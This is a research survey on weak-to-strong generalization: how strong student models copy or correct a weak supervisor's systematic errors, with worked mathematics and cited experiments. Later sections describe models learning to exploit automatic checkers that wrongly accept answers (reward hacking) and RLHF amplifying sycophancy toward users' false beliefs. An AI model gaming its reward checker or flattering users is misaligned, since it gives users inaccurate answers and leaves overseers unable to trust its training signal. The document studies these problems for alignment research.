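When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, students gained more over it as their own data became more balanced. If the supervisor had instead learned from the original, unbalanced data, students beat it on all four datasets when their own data was equally unbalanced, but their advantage shrank as the share of unusual images in their data rose towards one half.

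This second result may arise because the student never sees the true labels and the supervisor errs most often on the unusual images. With true labels, balanced data is the usual remedy for a spurious correlation. If the supervisor mislabels 40% of the unusual images and 5% of the rest, about 7% of the student's labels are wrong when 5% of the images are unusual, compared with 22.5% when half are. Some of the student's loss in the experiments could therefore come from having more wrong labels, whereas Burns and colleagues held the number of wrong labels fixed.

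A student could also beat a biased supervisor by relying on the background slightly less than the supervisor does, so a gain doesn't show that the student has stopped relying on it.

### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues proposed a remedy that doesn't require anyone to identify the unusual images. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they picked out the examples on which the student was most confident and trained it again on those, using a more forgiving loss called generalized cross-entropy:

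loss = (1 − *P^q*) / *q*

*P* is the probability that the student gives to the weak label, and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. The usual loss, −log *P*, grows without limit as *P* approaches zero, so a few wrong labels with very low *P* can have a large influence. The loss used here never exceeds 1/*q*.

They tested this with the two most mismatched combinations of data, in which either the supervisor's or the student's data was balanced and the other was not. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 cases. The average improvements, relative to ordinary weak-to-strong training, were:

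| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ (faces) | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| BG-COCO (cats and dogs) | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet-9 (objects) | 11.7% | no defined worst group |

All three failures occurred when the supervisor was biased and the student's data was balanced. In that setting, selecting confident examples mattered more than changing the loss. On Waterbirds, going back to the full set of examples lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for going back to the usual loss. When the supervisor's data was balanced instead, the two changes mattered about equally.

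Selecting by confidence helps a biased supervisor's student partly because it discards a disproportionate number of the unusual images, which brings the student's data closer to the supervisor's. This works as long as the student is less confident about the images that the supervisor mislabels. A student that had thoroughly learned an error rule could be confident about those examples, and the selection would then keep the wrong labels. Liu and colleagues' results don't rule this out for simpler rules, such as the one about length.

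In one simulation, good pretraining delayed the student's copying of its supervisor's bias but did not prevent it. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) used a systematically biased supervisor and varied how closely the student's pretrained representation matched the intended task. After a short training run, a perfectly matched student had almost no error. In a much longer run, a poorly matched student never overtook its supervisor. A well-matched student quickly did, but it lost its advantage after prolonged training as it began to fit the supervisor's bias.

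### Uniform and confusable wrong labels

If a question has more than two possible answers, an experimenter can choose which wrong label to give as well as which examples to mislabel. Uniform noise spreads wrong labels evenly over the wrong options. With confusable noise, the wrong label is always a plausible one, so a support request about logging in might get the label for password problems. The mislabeled examples are still chosen at random, so the errors only partly follow a rule.

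Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared the two on Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters that sorts texts into named options. They trained it on 2,818 short texts that a larger language model had written and labeled. They gave the same labels to a much simpler classifier based on counts of words and characters. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to clean labels:

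| Wrong labels | Laya | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, uniform | −0.2 | −3.1 |
| 20%, uniform | −3.4 | −6.9 |
| 40%, uniform | −8.7 | −19.5 |
| 20%, confusable | −7.4 | −10.1 |
| 40%, confusable | not run | −35.1 |

For Laya, 20% confusable noise did more than twice as much damage as 20% uniform noise, and almost as much as 40%. The right label was still the most common one for every option, so with enough data the model should have learned it. But it had only about 80 examples per option on average, so a wrong label could easily outnumber the right one by chance among similar texts. The same explanation fits the simple classifier's collapse at 40% confusable noise, where the right label is only slightly more common than the wrong one, at 60 to 40. Rolnick and colleagues' network also failed when the right label was only slightly more common than a wrong one.

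Each of Laya's noisy results comes from a single training run. Khan and Misri also point out that confusable noise differs from their other kind of noise in two ways: it concentrates the wrong labels on one option, and that option is one the model already tends to confuse with the right one. Separating these effects would take a third condition, in which all the wrong labels go to one arbitrary option.

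*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) provides some evidence that concentration matters by itself. Bodner studied similar models, but instead of training them, he put labeled examples into the prompt, some of them wrong. When 30% of the examples in the pool had wrong labels, a model called Jev lost 3.9 points with uniform errors and 7.0 with confusable ones. In another test, Jev lost 13.8 points more when all the wrong labels were assigned to one rival than when they were spread out. All six other models he tested on fresh examples also did worse when the errors were concentrated, by 2.8 to 10.1 points. Jev did much better when Bodner deleted the affected examples than when he mislabeled them, so most of the harm came from the wrong information and not from the loss of correct examples.

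Both studies differ greatly from weak-to-strong training. Laya learned from labels that a larger model generated and the experimenters then corrupted, so it had no weak supervisor. Bodner's models could read the wrong labels while answering, so his setup is more like Burns and colleagues' third experiment than their first two.

### When a coherent error does less harm than noise

A coherent error isn't always worse than random noise. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) used a pretrained model, BiomedCLIP, to label three sets of medical images. It compared students trained on these labels with students trained on labels with random errors at the same rate. The students were scored by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

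On tissue slides, students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored 0.09 to 0.11 lower than students trained on the random labels. On photographs of skin lesions, they scored 0.08 to 0.20 lower. But on chest X-rays with 15 possible labels, they scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher.

On the X-rays, BiomedCLIP mainly distinguished normal images from abnormal ones, and Xu and colleagues applied this one judgement to all 15 labels. The resulting error rule is that every disease is more likely when an X-ray looks abnormal. This rule confuses diseases with one another, but it still carries useful information about each of them, whereas random flips carry none. For the label "No Finding", which means a healthy X-ray, BiomedCLIP's scores had an AUC of 0.284. This is much worse than guessing, as we would expect if the scores for that label rose with signs of disease. The harm from a coherent error therefore depends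 on how much true information the rule contains.

This study reverses the weak-to-strong arrangement, because its students were smaller than the model that labeled their data. Student size made little difference. On the tissue slides, six students ranging from 8 to 89 million parameters reached an AUC between 0.841 and 0.865 when most of their labels came from BiomedCLIP. The larger language models in Burns and colleagues' main experiments resisted their supervisors' mistakes somewhat better than smaller ones, but they had far more prior knowledge to draw on.

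Random noise can also harm language models. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), randomly reversing 40% of the labels on positive and negative reviews lowered the accuracy of Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) from 94% to 85%, and that of Qwen2 (half a billion) from 94% to 58%. A test of an error rule therefore needs a control with the same rate of random errors. Otherwise, researchers could blame the rule for damage that any wrong labels would have caused.

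Most studies that include this control find that random errors do less harm. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) trained image classifiers on structured mislabelling and found that they coped with low rates of it but collapsed at high rates, unlike classifiers trained on random noise. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes a model that learned to add longer and longer numbers by training on its own answers. The model's own biased mistakes did more harm than random numbers of the same length. Because the supervisor and the student were the same model, the mistakes were presumably very easy for the student to reproduce.

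Some kinds of mistake may also pass to a student more readily than others. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) examined a student trained on a language model's labels to find names in text. The language model had also made an error in 79% of the cases where the student missed a name, but in only 55% of the cases where the student found a name and gave it the wrong type. Some of this overlap must come from names that are hard for any model, so the figures overstate how much the student copied, but missed names seem to carry over more than wrong types do.

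### Automatic checkers with a blind spot

The clearest recent experiments with chosen error rules come from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and an automatic checker rewards the ones it accepts. The checker replaces the weak supervisor. According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), earlier studies gave checkers random errors and found that these did little harm to training.

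In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) instead gave the checker systematic errors on arithmetic problems. When the checker consistently rejected certain correct answers, the effect was similar to that of random noise, which mainly slows training. When it consistently accepted certain wrong answers, some models stopped improving too early and others collapsed. The overall error rate didn't predict which of these outcomes would occur.

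A likely reason for the difference is that a model can get around a wrongful rejection by giving the correct answer in another form, whereas a wrongful acceptance rewards it for being wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) adds that a model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones, and calls a wrongful acceptance exploitable if the model can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it.

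A given error rule may be more dangerous in reinforcement learning than in weak-to-strong training on fixed labels. With fixed labels, a student that copies a length rule is wrong only about as often as the rule is. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, so it can learn to make all of them long, which can increase the share that the rule gets wrong.

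## Why does a student inherit some errors and filter out others?

A student inherits the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and learn quickly, and filters out the rest. For a simple kind of student, a short geometric argument gives the exact size of each part. The same argument explains why students gained almost nothing in the nested-probe experiment, where each student had all of its supervisor's features.

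### The projection identity

Suppose the task is to give each reply a numerical score. Let *f* be a reply's true score and *e* the weak supervisor's error on it, so the supervisor's score is *f* + *e*. The student can output only weighted sums of a fixed list of features, and S is the set of all such sums. A model's risk is the average squared difference between its scores and the true scores.

With enough labels, training finds the member of S that lies closest to the supervisor's scores. This is called the projection onto S, and it works like finding the point on a floor directly beneath a lamp. The projection of a sum is the sum of the projections, so the student learns the part of *f* inside S plus the part of *e* inside S. Its remaining error consists of the part of *f* that it cannot express and the part of *e* that it has copied. These two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras's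 theorem their squares add up:

student's risk = (*f* outside S)² + (*e* inside S)²

supervisor's risk = (*e* outside S)² + (*e* inside S)²

Each square stands for an average over all inputs. Subtracting one line from the other gives the student's gain over its supervisor:

gain = (*e* outside S)² − (*f* outside S)²

Suppose two supervisors each have a risk of 0.20, and the part of *f* outside S contributes 0.02 to the student's risk. If 90% of the first supervisor's squared error lies inside S, its student's risk is 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20, the same as the supervisor's. If only 10% of the second supervisor's squared error lies inside S, its student's risk is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. The strong ceiling is a risk of 0.02 in both cases, because even a student trained on ground truth misses the part of *f* outside S. The PGR is therefore 0 with the first supervisor and 0.89 with the second, although both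 supervisors are equally accurate.

The identity also applies to the two supervisors introduced at the start, who are each wrong on 20% of replies. If a compliant reply is scored +1 and a non-compliant one −1, a wrong label is off by 2, so each supervisor has a risk of 0.2 × 2² = 0.80. The table shows what students with three different lists of features learn from unlimited labels, where any positive output counts as "compliant".

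| Features the student can use | Case A (random errors): risk / wrong answers | Case B (length rule): risk / wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reply follows the instruction | 0.16 / 0% | 0.32 / 0% |
| The same, plus whether it is long | 0.16 / 0% | 0.56 / 20% |
| The same, plus the combination of the two | 0.16 / 0% | 0.80 / 20% |

In case A, extra features make no difference. The random flips shrink the student's outputs from ±1 to ±0.6, but every output keeps the right sign.

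In case B, each extra feature brings more of the error inside S. Without the length feature, the student scores all non-compliant replies −0.2, which is on the correct side of zero. With it, the student scores the long non-compliant replies +0.4 and gets them all wrong. Its risk is lower than the supervisor's, but it makes exactly the same mistakes. Lower squared error therefore doesn't guarantee that the student has corrected any answers.

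### Misfit: how much the student failed to copy

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves a more general result, that the student's gain over its supervisor is at least as large as its misfit. The misfit is the student's average squared distance from the weak labels after training.

The proof uses a triangle whose corners are the supervisor, the student and the truth. If the angle at the student were less than 90 degrees, a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor. But the student is already as close to the supervisor as it can get, so the angle must be at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from supervisor to truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

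This argument assumes that the student can express the truth and that its possible functions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Weighted sums of fixed features form a convex set, and for them the gain exactly equals the misfit if the truth is in S. In case B, the three students' misfits of 0.48, 0.24 and 0 are also their gains.

Charikar and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic data and three sets of molecular measurements, and gain closely matched misfit. They concluded that the most useful weak supervisors may be those whose labels the student fits badly. This holds only if the poor fit comes from the supervisor's errors, because a student can also fit labels badly when it can't represent what is correct in them.

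*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) extends the identity to students that learn from a weighted mixture of several supervisors. In one example, the supervisors' average risk stays at 5, but their student ends up with a risk of 3 when the larger errors fall outside S and 6 when they fall inside it. In a simulation, supervisor accuracy and value to the student had a rank correlation of 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions, but only 0.34 when they had structure. Li and Cai built the simulation to illustrate the point, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect among real supervisors.

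A student can also inherit its supervisor's omissions. A small model that can't detect sarcasm will label sarcastic reviews by their literal meaning, and a larger model that does represent sarcasm will learn from these labels that sarcasm is irrelevant. The student's greater ability doesn't protect it, because an ability only helps if it is needed to fit the labels. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the harmful part of the supervisor's error more generally as what the supervisor can't learn but the student could have learned.

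### Students that have room to copy everything

Large language models often improve on the small models that supervise them, even though they can represent nearly any error a small model makes, so that S would seem to contain almost all of *e*. Limited data and limited training time are two possible explanations.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that a shortage of data alone can prevent a student from reproducing its supervisor exactly. The student in the paper has the same capacity as the supervisor and trains to convergence, with no penalty on large weights. But it sees only *m* examples, which confine its solution to an *m*-dimensional part of the space of possible weights.

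Training time is the limit in Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*. They studied two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and fixed, and only the second layer learns. The student has far more units than the supervisor. Trained for long enough, it copies the supervisor completely, but it learns different patterns at different speeds. After a training time *t*, the share of a pattern that it has learned is

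1 − e^(−λ*t*)

where e is the base of natural logarithms and λ is the pattern's learning speed. At *t* = 5, a student has learned 99% of a pattern with λ = 1 but only 5% of one with λ = 0.01. By *t* = 500 it has learned 99% of the slow pattern as well.

In these networks, the student learns the patterns that make up the intended task quickly. The supervisor has too few units, so much of its error falls in patterns the student learns slowly, and stopping training early removes that part of the error. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar filter in linear models, where the student removes noise left over from the supervisor's training. But this kind of filter won't remove errors that follow a rule the student learns as quickly as the task.

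Medvedev and colleagues also proved a limit on how much students of this kind can improve. Let L be the supervisor's risk, on a scale where always answering zero has a risk of 1. If the supervisor is the best its features allow, then at any stopping time

student's risk ≥ ¼ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² ≥ ¾ L²

| Supervisor's risk | Lowest possible risk for the student |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.20 | 0.034 |
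| 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 |

A student can far outperform a good supervisor, but not one that is barely better than guessing. Training a chain of students, each on the labels of the one before, doesn't remove this limit. If an optimally trained supervisor has risk L, the average square of its outputs is only 1 − L. No student's outputs have a larger average square than its teacher's, so every student has a root-mean-square error of at least 1 − √(1 − L). Squaring this gives a risk of at least L²/4, however long the chain.

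*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that a common type of network can achieve the best improvement this limit allows, with the student's risk proportional to the square of the supervisor's. The proof covers a restricted class of tasks and assumes that the network's features behave statistically like Gaussian variables. Neither the limit nor this result applies to a supervisor with a planted error rule, because such a supervisor is not the best predictor its features allow.

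### Mistakes with correct neighbours

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer an explanation called pseudolabel correction, which deals directly with right and wrong answers. A pseudolabel is a label produced by a model or a rule. Their theory assumes that a student usually gives the same answer to similar inputs, such as two paraphrases of one review.

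Suppose a supervisor labels a review and four paraphrases of it, and gets one of the five wrong. A student that treats all five alike will disagree with four labels if it copies the mistake, but with only one if it corrects it. Training to match the labels therefore favours correction. More generally, the student corrects the mistakes that it can't fit without getting similar, correctly labeled examples wrong.

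The theory requires mislabeled examples to have enough correctly labeled neighbours, a property that Lang and colleagues call expansion. An expansion of 0.8 means that any sizeable group containing 10% of the correctly labeled examples has neighbours among at least 8% of the mislabeled ones. Without expansion, the student's true error could be as high as its disagreement with the weak labels plus the supervisor's error rate. Higher expansion reduces how much the supervisor's errors add to this upper bound.

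Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews with a deliberately crude supervisor. It called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained language model's representation of the text. These are its worst results from five training runs, on reviews that the rule covered:

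| True sentiment | Expansion | Supervisor's error | Student's disagreement with the labels | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 35% |

The same student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones. The theory had predicted this difference. Its bound on the student's error was 5% for negative reviews, well below the supervisor's error rate, but 37% for positive reviews, above the supervisor's rate.

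Which errors a student inherits depends heavily on how it represents its input. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier based on word counts could match every weak label, and so correct none of the errors, by giving a positive weight to "incredible", a negative weight to "horrible" and no weight to any other word.

Errors that follow a rule with a clean boundary escape correction in the same way. In case B, the paraphrases of a 600-word reply will mostly be long as well, so if the original is mislabeled, most of its neighbours are too. Only replies close to the 300-word limit have neighbours on the other side of it. A student can therefore copy the mistake throughout the error region and treat neighbouring replies differently only near the limit. To correct the mistake, the student would have to treat a long reply and a much shorter version of it as similar, which means largely ignoring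 length.

Lang and colleagues prove that the expansion condition fails whenever some function available to the student matches the supervisor on every labeled example. Their theorem then doesn't guarantee that the student will correct the supervisor's errors, though the student still may. This seriously limits the theorem's use for strong students, which can probably match almost any weak supervisor with enough training.

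### When the student lacks the right hypothesis

A Bayesian account explains the same effect. A pretrained student might have only two hypotheses about who wrote its labels, a competent person or an incompetent one. If the labels are right 90% of the time, neither hypothesis fits exactly, so the student adopts the closer one, the competent person. It then answers as a competent person would, which makes it more accurate than its labels.

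On this account, a sufficiently strong student should do worse, because it will have the missing hypothesis, which is to imitate the supervisor exactly. Exact imitation may require a student much stronger than its supervisor, just as emulating an old games console takes far more computing power than the console had. The account fits the finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes, but it also suggests that the trend could reverse if the gap between student and supervisor were wide enough.

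Leaving out the hypothesis that the supervisor is right 90% of the time and wrong at random would do no harm, but leaving out the hypothesis that it is right except that it always passes long replies would.

Evidence for such a rule builds up quickly. Suppose 10 of 100 labels are wrong, and each hypothesis allows a 5% chance that any label departs from its prediction. The hypothesis "these are correct answers" gives each wrong label a probability of 0.05. A hypothesis that includes the supervisor's error rule gives each one 0.95, so every wrong label favours it by a factor of 19. After 10 wrong labels the factor is about 6 trillion, or 42 bits of evidence. If the student's prior favoured the intended task by 20 bits (about a million to one), five systematic errors would outweigh it.

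Random errors don't have this effect, because specifying which 10 of 100 labels are wrong takes about 44 bits, slightly more than the 42 bits the student would save by predicting them. This quantifies Yudkowsky's point about compactly describable errors. Gradient descent is not exact Bayesian inference, so the calculation shows which way the evidence points but not how many examples a real model would need.

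### The same labels in two worlds

So far we have known which part of the labels was true and which was error, but a student is trained only on their sum, *f* + *e*. Adding any quantity to *f* and subtracting it from *e* leaves every label unchanged. In case B, the labels fit a supervisor who wants replies that follow the instruction but mistakes long replies for compliant ones equally as well as one who wants replies that are either compliant or long and makes no mistakes.

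Li and Cai show that this ambiguity affects practical decisions, even with unlimited weak labels. In their example, each input has three independent features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. There are two supervisors:

supervisor 1 = 2*u* + *z* + *v*

supervisor 2 = −2*u* + *z* − *v*

In one world, the true answer is ½*u* + *v*. In the other, it is −½*u* − *v*. The inputs and weak labels are the same in both worlds, and so are the students. For example, a student of supervisor 1 always learns 2*u* + *z*. Comparing each model with the truth gives these risks:

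| | Truth is ½*u* + *v* | Truth is −½*u* − *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | +3 |
| Student trained on ground truth | 1 | 1 |

In the first world, supervisor 1 is right about *v*, and the student loses something true by dropping *v*, which it can't represent. In the second world, supervisor 1 is wrong about *v*, so the student drops an error. The misfit is 1 in both worlds, but it doesn't guarantee a gain here because the student can't express the truth, as Charikar and colleagues' result assumes it can.

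The gains are reversed for supervisor 2. The best training mixture gives supervisor 1 a weight of 5/8 in the first world and 3/8 in the second. Any method that relies only on the weak labels must use the same weights in both worlds. Equal weights are the safest choice, but in either world they raise the student's risk by 0.25 compared with the best mixture, and more weak labels can't remove this increase.

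### What a few clean labels settle

The missing information can be very small. Let *q* be the leftover part of the weak labels, which the student did not absorb. For a student that projects onto S,

gain = misfit − 2 × average of (*f* × *q*)

The misfit is observable, so the only unknown is the average product of the true answer and the leftover *q*. We can get an unbiased estimate of this average from a small set of clean labels by multiplying each label by *q* on the same input and taking the mean. In the example, *q* is *v*, and the product is always positive in the first world and always negative in the second, so a single exact clean label is enough to tell them apart.

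Real cases will have more than two candidate worlds, and clean labels may be noisy. Li and Cai show that the number of clean labels needed to decide whether a student beats its supervisor grows with the noise variance divided by the square of the margin. Halving the margin quadruples the number of labels. Deciding many such questions at once takes more labels only if the questions are distinct. In their simulation, about 100 to 110 clean labels sufficed for 2 to 256 questions that duplicated one another. For independent questions, the number rose from 175 for 2 questions to 749 for 256.

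Choosing the best mixture of *m* supervisors can also take far fewer clean labels than training the student directly. With *n* clean labels, the expected excess risk is at most proportional to (*m* − 1)/*n*, whatever the size of the student's representation. For five supervisors, the choice amounts to estimating four numbers. As clean labels become more plentiful, training on them alone eventually does better than using the best mixture, unless that mixture is nearly perfect.

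These estimates assume that the clean labels cover the error region. If the region contains a share *p* of inputs, *n* randomly chosen clean labels all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the length rule in case B, where *p* is 20%, twenty labels all miss it about 1% of the time. For a rule that affects 1% of inputs, a hundred labels all miss it 37% of the time. Clean labels drawn only from easy questions may never reach the error region.

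### Inferring what an irrational person wants

A similar problem arises when a machine infers people's preferences from their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which represents the person's goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions.

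Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with any given behaviour, because some planner would always turn that reward into that behaviour. A person who loses at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and choose moves that achieve it. Even knowing how the person would act in every situation doesn't settle which is true. In weak-to-strong training, the reward corresponds to the intended task, the planner's biases to the error rule, and the behaviour to the weak labels.

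Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to resolve such ambiguity, fails here. If a planner and a reward explain someone's behaviour, so does a planner that does the reverse of what its reward recommends, paired with the negative of the original reward. This second pair is almost exactly as simple as the first. Other explanations are also at least close to the simplest, including that the person wants nothing and follows fixed habits, or that their only goal is to do whatever they do.

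They also argue that the explanation most people would accept is much more complex than these. This argument is weaker because it rests on qualitative evidence, such as the difficulty of specifying human biases. A complicated explanation could still be the simplest one that fits, as the laws of physics may be. But the tie between a pair and its opposite doesn't depend on this step. A student may not need to separate goals from mistakes if it only has to predict behaviour, but it does need to if it has to improve on that behaviour.

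Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these can't come from behaviour alone. Clean labels play a similar role in weak-to-strong training. Experimenters have these labels because they know the ground truth. For questions that no person can answer reliably, people would have to obtain clean labels in some other way or replace them with assumptions about the supervisor's errors.

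### Where the mathematics departs from language models

The projection identity assumes a linear student, squared loss and fixed features. Fine-tuning a language model on a classification task normally breaks all three assumptions.

Linearity means that training on a mixture of two sets of labels produces the same mixture of the students trained on each set. Fine-tuning a whole network doesn't have this property, and Li and Cai note that retuning the training settings for each set of labels is enough to break it. Even some linear students don't satisfy the simple identity. For example, an early-stopped student underestimates the patterns it is learning, and the supervisor's errors can partly cancel this underestimate.

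Language models are usually trained with cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes low probabilities for the given label. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the misfit result to this loss, but only for an unusual training method. Their method penalizes the student for giving a high probability to an answer when the supervisor gives it a low one, whereas ordinary training penalizes the student for giving a low probability when the supervisor gives a high one. The method also needs the supervisor's probabilities, because labels of 0 or 1 would make the penalty infinite for any student that was less than certain.

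The theorem's convexity assumption is also a problem, because the average of two neural networks is not generally a network of the same form. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore had the student average the outputs of many classifiers, and found in experiments that about 100 were enough for the gain to follow the misfit closely. *On the Emergence of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) removes the convexity requirement and relates the expected gain to the expected misfit.

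The assumption of fixed features may be the most important one for language models, because fine-tuning can change what the student represents, and therefore S. Wu and colleagues defend linear models by arguing that fine-tuning a large language model often changes its features very little. They cite evidence that a linear model over fixed features approximately describes the process, and Liu and colleagues use the same approximation to analyse spurious correlations. Oh and colleagues instead analysed a student that learns its features. When data was scarce, this student could fit its training labels exactly and generalize either well or badly, depending on how much data it had. A fixed S would not capture this change in what the student learns.

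Assuming fixed features also gives a misleading picture of scale. In the table for cases A and B, a more capable student has extra features, which can only bring more of the supervisor's error inside S. But larger language models copied fewer mistakes. A larger pretrained model may represent the same inputs differently, rather than just adding features to a smaller model's list. In Liu and colleagues' theory, students gain more when their representations differ more from the supervisor's. Scale can therefore reduce copying if it moves the student's representation away from the supervisor's errors, but it doesn't protect against an error rule that the larger model represents just as well.

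## What happens when the supervisor's errors favour answers that flatter it?

A supervisor that rates flattering or persuasive answers more highly can teach its student to flatter and persuade, sometimes making its answers less accurate. The size of this effect varies widely between training runs, and training sometimes reduces flattery. Most of the evidence comes from supervisors that were at least as capable as their students, so it is only indirect evidence about weak-to-strong training.

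### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Supervisor errors can be adversarial in three ways. They can fall on examples where the student is most confident in the right answer, as when Burns and colleagues reversed the ceiling model's most confident correct answers. They can favour traits other than correctness, such as agreeing with the supervisor, praising it or sounding authoritative. Finally, a model can find the errors by trying many answers and learning to repeat the wrong ones that the supervisor accepts.

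Misplaced labels harm the student even if it simply fits them. A supervisor's preference for flattery, like the length rule, does more harm when the student writes its own answers. A model that searches for errors can exploit any mistake the supervisor makes consistently, whether or not the bias is already known.

Most studies of flattery involve search too, because developers usually train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

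### A score that mixes quality with flattery

Suppose a supervisor scores each answer as

score = quality + *b* × flattery

where *b* is the weight it puts on flattery. Suppose also that quality and flattery vary independently among the student's answers, each following a standard normal distribution (an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The student writes 16 answers and the supervisor picks the one with the highest score.

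The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so an unbiased judge (*b* = 0) picks an answer whose quality is, on average, 1.77 above the mean. If *b* = 1, the score has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41, and the winning score averages 1.41 × 1.77 = 2.50. Quality and flattery contribute equally to that score, so the winner averages only 1.25 above the mean in quality and also 1.25 above it in flattery.

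Random noise with the same variance would reduce the gain in quality from a single selection by just as much, because half of the winning score would be luck. But averaging the scores of ten judges with independent noise raises the gain from 1.25 to 1.68, while averaging ten judges with the same bias towards flattery leaves it at 1.25. Training on many judgements averages out noise in much the same way. The student can also learn to produce flattering answers, which it can't do with luck. If it learns to match its winning answers after each round and the spread of its answers stays the same, four rounds of selection raise its average flattery by 5 standard deviations.

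Quality still improves in this example, because flattery and quality are unrelated. They conflict when a user holds a false belief, since an answer that agrees with the user is then wrong. If their correlation is *r*, the gains become

quality: 1.77 (1 + *br*) / √(1 + *b*² + 2*br*)

flattery: 1.77 (*b* + *r*) / √(1 + *b*² + 2*br*)

With a correlation of −0.6, the best of 16 answers compares with the average answer as follows:

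| Weight on flattery (*b*) | Gain in quality | Gain in flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | −1.06 |
| 0.6 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 | −0.22 | 1.53 |

A biased judge still reduces flattery if its bias *b* is below 0.6. Above 0.6, flattery increases, and above 1.67, the quality of the answers also falls.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a more general result that doesn't assume normal distributions. Weak optimization makes a model agree with a user's false belief more often if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Optimization multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by a factor that depends on the rewards of the two groups. If the factor is 3, a model that agreed 50% of the time will agree 75% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 2.9% of the time. A student that is confident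 of the truth therefore starts with little flattery to amplify. Stronger optimization gives the highest rewards more influence, so a few flattering answers with very high scores can make agreement more common even if agreeing answers earn less on average.

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong guess to factual questions. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the guess and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers earned a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger samples made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

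### Do people prefer flattering answers?

People's choices favour flattery, but only modestly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used the comparisons to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. People also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

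In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared convincing answers that agreed with the user to answers that corrected the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, preferred the flattering answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. This partly reflects a preference for detail, because the bare corrections gave no explanation and each flattering answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model usually preferred corrections that included an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the flattering answer to these 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

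The "hardest" misconceptions were the ones that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, so the reward model may have made some of these mistakes because it failed to identify the claims as false, rather than because it favoured agreement. The crowd-workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes are evidence that the answers persuaded them rather than flattered them.

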